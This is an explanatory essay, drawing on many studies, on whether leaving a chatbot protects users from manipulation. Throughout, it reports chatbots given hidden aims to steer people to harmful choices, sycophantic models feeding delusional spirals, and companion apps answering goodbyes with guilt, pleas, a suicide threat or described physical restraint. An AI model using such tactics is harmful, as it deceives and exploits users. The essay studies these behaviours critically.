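# How far disengagement protects users against persuasive or manipulative AI systems

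## Why might leaving protect people, and what has to go right?

Developers, regulators and campaigners have all asked how far AI chatbots might manipulate their users. A common reply is that users can leave. Somebody who finds a chatbot dishonest, flattering or pushy can close the window, delete the app or move to a rival without anyone's permission. Whether this protects people depends on how many users notice manipulation, how many of those leave and stay away, and what effect the manipulation has already had by then.

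### Persuasion, manipulation and leaving

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it gives a smoker the true figures on lung cancer, and manipulation when it tells a lonely user that nobody else will ever understand them. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges them.

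Many definitions add that manipulation is hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, goes further and calls the covert kinds the most dangerous and the most effective. That is awkward for anyone who relies on exit, because the person has to see the very thing that the manipulation conceals. (Some manipulation happens in plain view, of course. A guilt trip can work on someone who knows perfectly well that it is a guilt trip.)

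Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. It causes outcome harm only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. By the time a user has a reason to leave, the process harm has already happened, so leaving can at best prevent outcome harm. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their minds or behaviour, so a user who leaves because of a crude trick may be avoiding one that would have failed anyway.

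Disengagement, or exit, covers several different acts. Ending a conversation stops one exchange but leaves the account and the habit in place. Taking a break stops use for a while, and cutting down reduces use without stopping it. Quitting means giving up a system for good. Switching means quitting one system for a rival, which helps only if the rival behaves better. Never starting is the only choice that prevents all exposure to the product, but the person has to make it without having used the product.

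An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Browning (2026), a judge writing in a law journal, describes companions as digital personas that offer emotional support, show empathy and ask users personal questions unprompted. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, serves many tasks. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) contrasts tool-like products with companions, which companies market as substitutes for human relationships. It reports average use of up to 93 minutes a day for Character.AI, a popular companion app. The two categories overlap, however. Browning says that therapy and companionship became the leading use of generative AI chatbots in 2025, and that much of that use takes place on general-purpose assistants. Deleting an app can therefore mean losing a search tool or a confidant, depending on how the person used it.

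### The case for exit

Chatbot users start each conversation and can end it with a tap. A company can make cancelling tedious, but it cannot force anyone to keep chatting. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, bases an argument about autonomy on this control. It argues that people decide what to ask, which responses to keep and how to use them, and that adults are "neither impervious to nor helpless before AI's influence". FIRE also argues that treating every adult as if they were on suicide watch would chill open discourse.

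Leaving also has a practical advantage over regulation. A regulator who wants to forbid manipulation has to define where legitimate persuasion ends, and experts disagree about that. Users can leave a system simply because they dislike it. Leaving therefore works even against manipulative techniques that no one has identified yet, and the system stays available to people who are happy with it.

People also abandon many apps soon after trying them. Someone who quits a chatbot after three days because it is dull avoids any manipulation that would have come later, even if they never suspected it. *Sovereignty of the Apps* (2016), an analysis of phone data from 2015, found that only 36% of an app's users were still using it one day after first opening it, and fewer than 30% after a week. RevenueCat, a company that manages subscriptions for app makers, tracked paid subscriptions that began between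 July 2024 and June 2025 across 3,519 AI apps. On annual plans, AI apps kept an average of 21.1% of subscriptions after a year, compared with 30.7% for apps without AI. RevenueCat counts subscriptions rather than people, so a customer who changes plan counts as a loss.

These figures exaggerate how readily people leave apps, though, because hardly anybody cares about most apps. In the 2015 data, the hundred most popular apps kept 68% of users after a day and more than half after a week. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which uses a panel of American e-mail receipts, reports that 80.4% of the 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025 were still paying six months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, since the panel misses some cancellations. People readily leave apps that bore them, but that tells us rather little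 about whether they would leave apps that have a hold on them.

The most developed theory of how departures affect organisations is in the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks how firms and other organisations recover when their quality slips. Unhappy customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue, which prompts managers to look for the cause. Hirschman thought this worked best with a mix of alert and inert customers, because the alert ones alert managers to the problem by leaving, while the inert ones keep the firm in business long enough to fix it. Applied to chatbots, this is the most attractive case for exit, because a watchful minority who leave could protect people who never noticed a problem.

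Hirschman also recognized that exit can fail to make firms improve. If several rivals share a fault, each loses dissatisfied customers to the others but gains theirs in return, so none feels much pressure to fix it. Loyalty also delays exit, because attached customers hope for improvement and stay longer than quality alone would justify. He thought this delay could be useful, since customers who stay have a reason to complain and the firm gets time to improve. But he was writing about firms whose lapses were unintended. A companion app's main product is attachment, so the company partly controls what delays exit, and it would not see a manipulative feature that keeps people paying as a lapse.

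### Protecting the leaver and disciplining the company

The ability to leave might protect users in two ways. Leaving might protect the person who leaves, and the threat of departures might make companies behave well, which would also protect those who stay. Either could happen without the other. A user who quits may be safe even if the company never notices, and fear of losing many users may lead a company to treat even those who would never leave well.

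The threat of leaving can be real. In early 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took over a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million from its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Users called a boycott, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Within days OpenAI had amended the contract to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the original rollout had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*). The episode closely fits Hirschman's account, but users were reacting to a public decision that newspapers had covered, and no such coverage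 alerts a user whose chatbot is steering them in a private conversation.

The chatbot's own behaviour was at fault in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users' early reactions nonetheless favoured the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that this version won the internal comparison because people came back to it more often. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, four days after the rollout started, amid a loud public backlash. Public complaint,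 which Hirschman calls voice, led to the withdrawal, whereas return rates, the nearest thing the company had to a measure of exit, had counted in the update's favour.

Four months later, OpenAI did respond to the threat of exit. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users were furious. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," one wrote in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI restored the old model to paying customers within days, amid the cancellations that Ticong (2025) described in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Customer pressure worked quickly, but it moved the company towards what its most attached users wanted, which may or may not have been good for them. Companies that watch departures learn what makes people stay, and the threat of exit gives them no reason to remove manipulation that people enjoy.

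### The chain of conditions

For the person who leaves, exit works as a safeguard only if six things hold:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. Having noticed, they decide to leave.
3. Having decided, they carry it out.
4. Having left, they stay away.
5. The harm was not already done.
6. The influence does not return by another route.

The first four form a sequence, and their joint probability is a product. Write *N* for noticing, *D* for deciding, *C* for carrying it out and *S* for staying away:

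$$P(\text{gone for good}) = P(N) \times P(D \mid N) \times P(C \mid N, D) \times P(S \mid N, D, C)$$

The bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to people who completed the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of manipulated users notice, 70% of those decide to leave, 80% of those manage it, and 60% of those stay away. The product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.168, so out of 1,000 manipulated users, 500 notice, 350 decide to leave, 280 leave and 168 stay away.

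In this example, five in six people end up unprotected even though no single step looks disastrous, because each step loses some of the people who got through the earlier ones. Even if every step worked for 90% of the people who reached it, about a third of users would end up unprotected. For 80% of users to leave for good, each step would have to work for nearly 95% of the people who reached it.

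The product also shows where a remedy could help most. A perfect cancellation button would raise the third factor from 0.8 to 1, but the total only to 0.21. Getting everyone to notice trouble would double the total to 0.336 if the newly alerted people were as willing to leave as the rest. That is doubtful, since people who notice trouble unaided are probably more wary.

The last two conditions can only lower the total. A false belief, lost money or a broken friendship may remain after the person stops using the app, and the same influence may reach them through a rival product or a friend who still uses the old one. If each condition held for four in five people, again an invented figure, about 108 of the 168 would remain.

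The chain is a simplification, and it errs in both directions. It leaves out people who quit from boredom, and it gives everyone only one attempt, when somebody who fails in January can try again in March, after two more months of exposure. It also treats leaving as all or nothing, although cutting down may remove much of the harm. Researchers can't simply fill in the factors from separate studies, either. For instance, trials that pay people to stop using a service show how many go back afterwards, but those people left for money, and someone who left because they felt manipulated may behave quite differently. Some companion apps answer a goodbye with a plea to stay, which lowers the third factor only for their own users.

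An average of 0.168 could also come from very unequal groups. Suppose 80% of users are casual, with a 20% chance of leaving for good, and the other 20% are heavy users with a 4% chance. The average is still 0.168, but if the heavy users spend ten times as long with the chatbot as the casual users, leaving removes only about 9% of the total hours of exposure.

Those numbers are invented too, but real usage splits similarly. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from an app analytics firm, tracked American mobile users up to April 2026. In a given month, half of the low-frequency users of AI apps dropped out. Almost no high-frequency users did, and those who cut back moved to medium use. Roughly a quarter of those who had dropped out came back each month, mostly as low-frequency users. Frequency is a poor measure of attachment and a worse one of manipulation, since a programmer who consults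 an assistant all day counts as a high-frequency user. Still, most of the departures that make leaving look easy come from low-frequency users, who were the least exposed to begin with.

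## Do people notice manipulation and want to leave?

The first two steps in the chain, noticing manipulation and deciding to leave because of it, are hard to study in ordinary use because often neither users nor observers can tell that manipulation took place. Researchers get around this by building manipulative AI systems themselves.

### Spotting a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people a chatbot adviser and a set of hypothetical decisions. Some participants faced financial choices, such as which product to buy, and others emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking to the chatbot. The study used three chatbots. A neutral one tried to help, a manipulative one had secret instructions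 to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral agent (both figures appear in the paper). In the emotional scenarios, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one.

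Most of the manipulated participants liked their adviser. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% found the plain manipulative agent helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%. In their feedback on the financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants with the plain manipulative agent and 28.9% of those whose agent used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while nobody with the neutral agent did. In the emotional scenarios, 8.1% and 9.7% mentioned such signs, compared with 2.5% for the neutral agent, a difference small enough to be chance.

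These percentages are lower bounds, because Sabour and colleagues never asked participants directly whether the agent had a hidden aim, and anyone who suspected one but didn't say so was counted as not noticing. Participants also had nothing of their own at stake, so they had little reason to be vigilant. Even so, the figures are well below the 50% assumed in the earlier hypothetical example. If only 10% of manipulated users noticed and the later steps stayed the same, about 34 in 1,000 would leave for good instead of 168.

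In the financial scenarios, the tactics seem to have made people more likely to notice the manipulation without making them switch more often. The tactics were also mostly pleasant. In emotional conversations, 45.8% of the tactical agent's replies tried to make the user feel good and only 5.1% used a guilt trip, so a user watching for guilt trips would have missed most of the tactics.

Some evidence suggests that people resist the cruder appeals. Users recognise some companion apps' farewell messages as manipulative, and very intense relationship-seeking AI puts many people off. Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both with a covert goal. One was instructed to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's contained at least one manipulative cue.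 Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's goal, but disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief.

These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since a model may use guilt when someone is already resisting. The researchers also did not ask whether people had noticed the cues. But more manipulative cues did not reliably mean more influence, so even if people do recognize guilt and fear as manipulation, a chatbot with a hidden aim would lose little influence by avoiding them.

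### What an AI label tells people

A prominent policy proposal would require labels on AI-written content, which might alert people to covert influence they would otherwise miss. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels had no significant effect on how far messages moved people's views, how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they meant to share them. Participants read messages about public policies under an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

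Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent but were just as inclined to use the advice.

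Labels that identify AI authorship are nearly useless for chatbots, because users already know they are talking to an AI. Sabour's participants knew this too, but they did not know the agent's objective, which such a label does not disclose.

### Flattery that people like

A chatbot can also mislead people without any hidden aim. AI models tend to flatter their users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. This happens partly because developers train models on users' ratings, which favour agreeable answers. It is debatable whether sycophancy counts as manipulation, since nobody has to intend it. But it works through people's wish for approval, and leaving is an unreliable protection for the same reason, because users have to want to leave something pleasant.

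*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes, all of which the forum's users had decided against the poster. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One treated whatever the participant had done as justified, and the other treated it as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again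 13% higher. The two groups described their versions as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three such experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants, in *Science* under the same title.

This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned what people had done. People who intend to return also may not do so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison. In that study, 500 people chatted briefly with a flattering model, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and a challenging one that argued back, all without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were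 more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% preferred the neutral or challenging model, and those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, except for a control group, which had none. People felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, and three weeks should have been long enough for them to start tiring of flattery if they were going to. Their dropout rate did not differ significantly from that of people using the other two versions, although a completion bonus gave everyone a reason to stay.

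The flattering chatbot also changed how people saw human company. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them, and feel less need to discuss the matter further.

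These effects are small, around 0.2 standard deviations, and people in the three-week study spent no less time with others. They still weaken the case for relying on users to leave, because friends and family are best placed to say that a chatbot is wrong, and users of a flattering chatbot come to feel less need to ask them.

### How people rate the conversations that mislead them

In all these experiments, researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real use. The team, working partly at Anthropic, used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user will come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies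 were stalking them. In another, it wrote whole romantic messages for users who apparently sent them word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

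Where there were signs of actual harm, approval varied with the kind of harm. It was substantially below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Some told Claude, "I should have listened to my own intuition." But when users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, and most of them continued to believe it.

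A likely explanation is that someone who sends a badly judged message to an ex-partner soon gets a reply or is blocked, whereas someone can hold a false belief about a conspiracy for months without encountering anything that contradicts it. People may therefore notice bad advice sooner than a distorted picture of the world. The evidence for this is thin. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they counted regret only if the user expressed it to Claude in the same chat. They missed anyone who saw the problem a month later or simply stopped using Claude. They also used expressions of regret to help identify cases of harmful action, which makes the low ratings of those cases less surprising. Only a self-selected group of users rates conversations.

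### Delusional spirals

The extreme case is a delusional spiral, in which a chatbot and a user build a false belief together over many conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether careful reasoning would protect a user.

The simulated user is judging whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to her current confidence in it, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Genuine evidence points towards the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot passes on a random piece of genuine evidence, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. She assumes the chatbot is impartial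 and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Each piece of evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it points. If she has heard *n* more pieces for the false answer than for the true one, her odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

With a surplus of 12 pieces, the odds reach about 130 to 1. Her confidence in the false answer is then above 99%, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. Sycophancy makes such a surplus likely because once she leans slightly towards the false answer, she voices it more often, and each time the chatbot supplies more support for it. When the chatbot flattered her in every round, half of the simulated conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds.

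Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it flattered her. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. With heavier flattery the risk fell again because she soon saw through it, so in this model too, blatant manipulation is easier to notice than moderate manipulation. A sycophantic chatbot that only chose which true statements to mention was more dangerous to this user than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

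The simulated user has nobody else to talk to and cannot leave, so the simulation is a poor guide to how often real spirals happen. It does show that someone can know about flattery, reason perfectly and still go wrong. Two well-known cases fit this. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, the transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but carried on. Other users notice manipulation and don't object. Chandra and colleagues quote one research participant who thought that a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

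A second opinion ended Brooks's belief in his discovery. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the New York Times in August 2025 that he described it to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. His doubts about ChatGPT's sincerity had not been enough, perhaps because a flatterer can still be right about the mathematics. Gemini addressed the mathematics itself, and it had not spent weeks building the theory with him. One case is not enough to recommend this as a general cure, since a second chatbot might just as easily have endorsed the theory.

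In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. This may only mean that the most absorbed users had the most romantic conversations. The sample also includes only people who came to harm, so it leaves out anyone who found similar messages creepy and closed the app.

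Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, but *DelusionEval* (Moore et al., August 2026) tested current chatbots and found that they still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals.

### What outsiders see

Other people often notice problems that the user cannot see. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected, 95 from people who had been harmed themselves and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Clinicians read each report for signs of delusion and for loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that something was wrong. They found loss of insight in about 60% of the reports from others but only 22% of the first-hand reports.

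Some of that gap is inevitable, because a person who still believes a chatbot has made them a prophet is unlikely to report the harm it did. Outsiders may also have written mainly about the worst cases. Even so, in many serious cases someone other than the user was the first to see a reason to leave.

It is much less clear how often the outsider can then get the user to stop. Only eight of the 185 reports mentioned a recovery, while 30 described symptoms that were still going on. Most of the others did not mention either, so these figures do not give a recovery rate. Four of the outsiders' reports described a suicide. Outsiders also need to be close enough to the user to see what is happening, but 56.8% of all the reports described social isolation and a third described the breakdown of a relationship.

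## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

The smallest step in leaving a companion app is ending a single conversation. Some users say goodbye first, as they would to a friend, which gives the app advance notice that they are about to go. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment. He and two co-authors studied how often apps do so and whether it works.

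### How often people say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common parting phrases, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for well-being. They also appeared in 11.8% of conversations from an experiment in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. The rate could exceed half in very long conversations.

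The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because they searched whole conversations rather than just the endings, and longer conversations have more chances to contain a match. Most conversations in all three sets contained no farewell, and a user who closes the app without one gives the chatbot no goodbye to respond to.

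### Six ways to answer a farewell

The researchers next audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged which of the 1,200 replies were manipulative.

On five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative (an earlier version of the paper gave 43%). The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose.

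The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the chatbot claimed that it would suffer without the user ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In 20%, it pressed the user to answer questions such as "Why? Are you going somewhere?" In 16%, it tried to make the user curious, for instance by mentioning a selfie they might like to see. In 13%, it described holding the user back ("Grabs you by the arm before you can leave"). In 3%, it ignored the goodbye. msg global, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of a chatbot that responds to a farewell by asking about the user's favourite bubble tea. Some replies combined tactics, so the shares add to more than 100%.

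Not everyone would call "You're leaving already?" manipulative, since friends say it too. But even excluding replies that used this tactic, the five apps answered about a quarter of farewells with one of the other tactics.

### How long the tactics delay people

De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a kind goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. The experiment left out the rare sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

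The table gives the average results. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which people rated how much each reply would make them want to stop using an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
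| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The paper's best-known figure, a rise of up to 14 times in activity after the goodbye, is for messages sent after the curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The number of messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, which is nearly 16 times as many, so the researchers seem to be counting only the increase. With the hook, people sent Jessie about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. The messages were short, at about five words each.

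Some of this effect may have little to do with manipulation. The ordinary goodbye ended the conversation, but with the hook Jessie signaled that there was more to come, and most people who hear "one more thing" will ask what it is. Jessie didn't ask an innocent question in any version of the experiment, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much came from leaving the conversation unfinished.

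Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect in the statistical analysis, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra activity. With all five tactics, anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, probably because people wrote back to object and then left.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to Jessie at least once. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One answered Jessie's pleas with "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". A third of those who replied to the physical restraint reacted negatively ("Are you threatening me?"), compared with 4% of those who replied to the hook.

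In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after 15 minutes, so it works with hardly any prior relationship. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether appeals to guilt would work better on someone who had been talking to the same companion for months. They might well, and if so, these experiments understate the effect of such appeals on attached users.

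### A slow goodbye is not a failure to quit

The experiments measure how long people take to end one conversation, which is little evidence of whether they can give up a companion. Unlike someone trying to quit, the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. They had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes and had no account to delete or habit to break.

A rough calculation suggests that users lose little time directly to these tactics. If we weight each tactic's extra seconds by how often it appeared in the audit, the average farewell on the five apps keeps the user about 15 seconds longer. Somebody who said goodbye every day would lose about an hour and a half a year. Attached users may react more strongly than strangers, or they may learn to ignore the trick, but their reaction would have to be many times stronger for lost time to be the main concern. It would be more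 serious if repeated pleas made people feel that quitting was cruel, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

Some of the tactics also make people want to quit the app. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after physical restraint and 70 after the claim to suffer, while the curiosity hook made no significant difference. The ranking of the tactics is probably more reliable than the numbers, because none of the participants were using the app and the average of 46 suggests that many already weren't keen on it.

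In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a podcast report, De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses a curiosity hook. His own data suggest they are slightly better at it than that. Participants in the third experiment rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, although the hook did not make them want to leave. Noticing manipulation may still help in the moment. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a later talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

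Hirschman argued that losing customers pushes companies to change. If users do leave over needy or aggressive replies, companies have a commercial reason to remove those replies, but no such reason to remove the curiosity hook, which held people longest and did not make them want to quit.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, came closer to testing what happens when a user quits for good. In November 2025 they told the chatbots on five companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Replika's chatbot asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Nomi's wrote, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

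These were single messages to new accounts, so they show only that such replies occur. Users can also delete a chatbot without telling it, though those who do tell it probably care most about its answer. But leaving silently does not avoid every appeal. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps encouraged regular visits, for example through daily rewards, notifications or messages that expressed worry when the user had been away.

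### Companions that cling

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people much more attached than De Freitas's participants. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, while others used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

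Chen and Hiniker found that the companions kept users engaged throughout the relationship as well as at the end, partly by constantly asking follow-up questions. When a 19-year-old man told his Grok companion that he felt better after talking about a low mood, it asked him to describe the feeling further and added, "I've got all the time for you." A Replika user said that every time she wrote something, her companion "had something else to ask me".

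The companions also asked users for care. When one woman said good morning to hers and told him she loved him, he repeatedly asked whether she meant it. Another user told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears.

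Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, lists seven kinds, which also include starting arguments and discouraging contact with other people. Some can earn money directly. One of the 16 participants had a companion that blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

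The milder patterns also occur in general-purpose assistants. Hiniker and colleagues describe a loop in which ChatGPT or Claude praises a request, answers it and then offers to do something more. Such an offer is often useful, and a user can ignore it without feeling guilty. Refusing a companion can be harder. One user said she sometimes had the chatbot replace a plea such as "Don't abandon me" with a different reply, but felt bad afterwards, as if she had ignored what it said.

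Three of the 16 described trying to leave. The woman with the Replika companion decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. The relationship still ended within three months of starting. When she logged in again several years later to find old chats for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

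The second woman was using a character on Character.AI that another user had created. He was based on a book character with a mental illness, but she did not know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he insulted her and told her to change out of a dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with him, he replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." This frightened her badly. She did leave, but she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

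The third, a 20-year-old man, decided to quit an app called Kindroid but couldn't stick to it. The animated companions, whose faces and mouths moved when they talked, drew him back: "oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid." He did not blame a plea or a threat.

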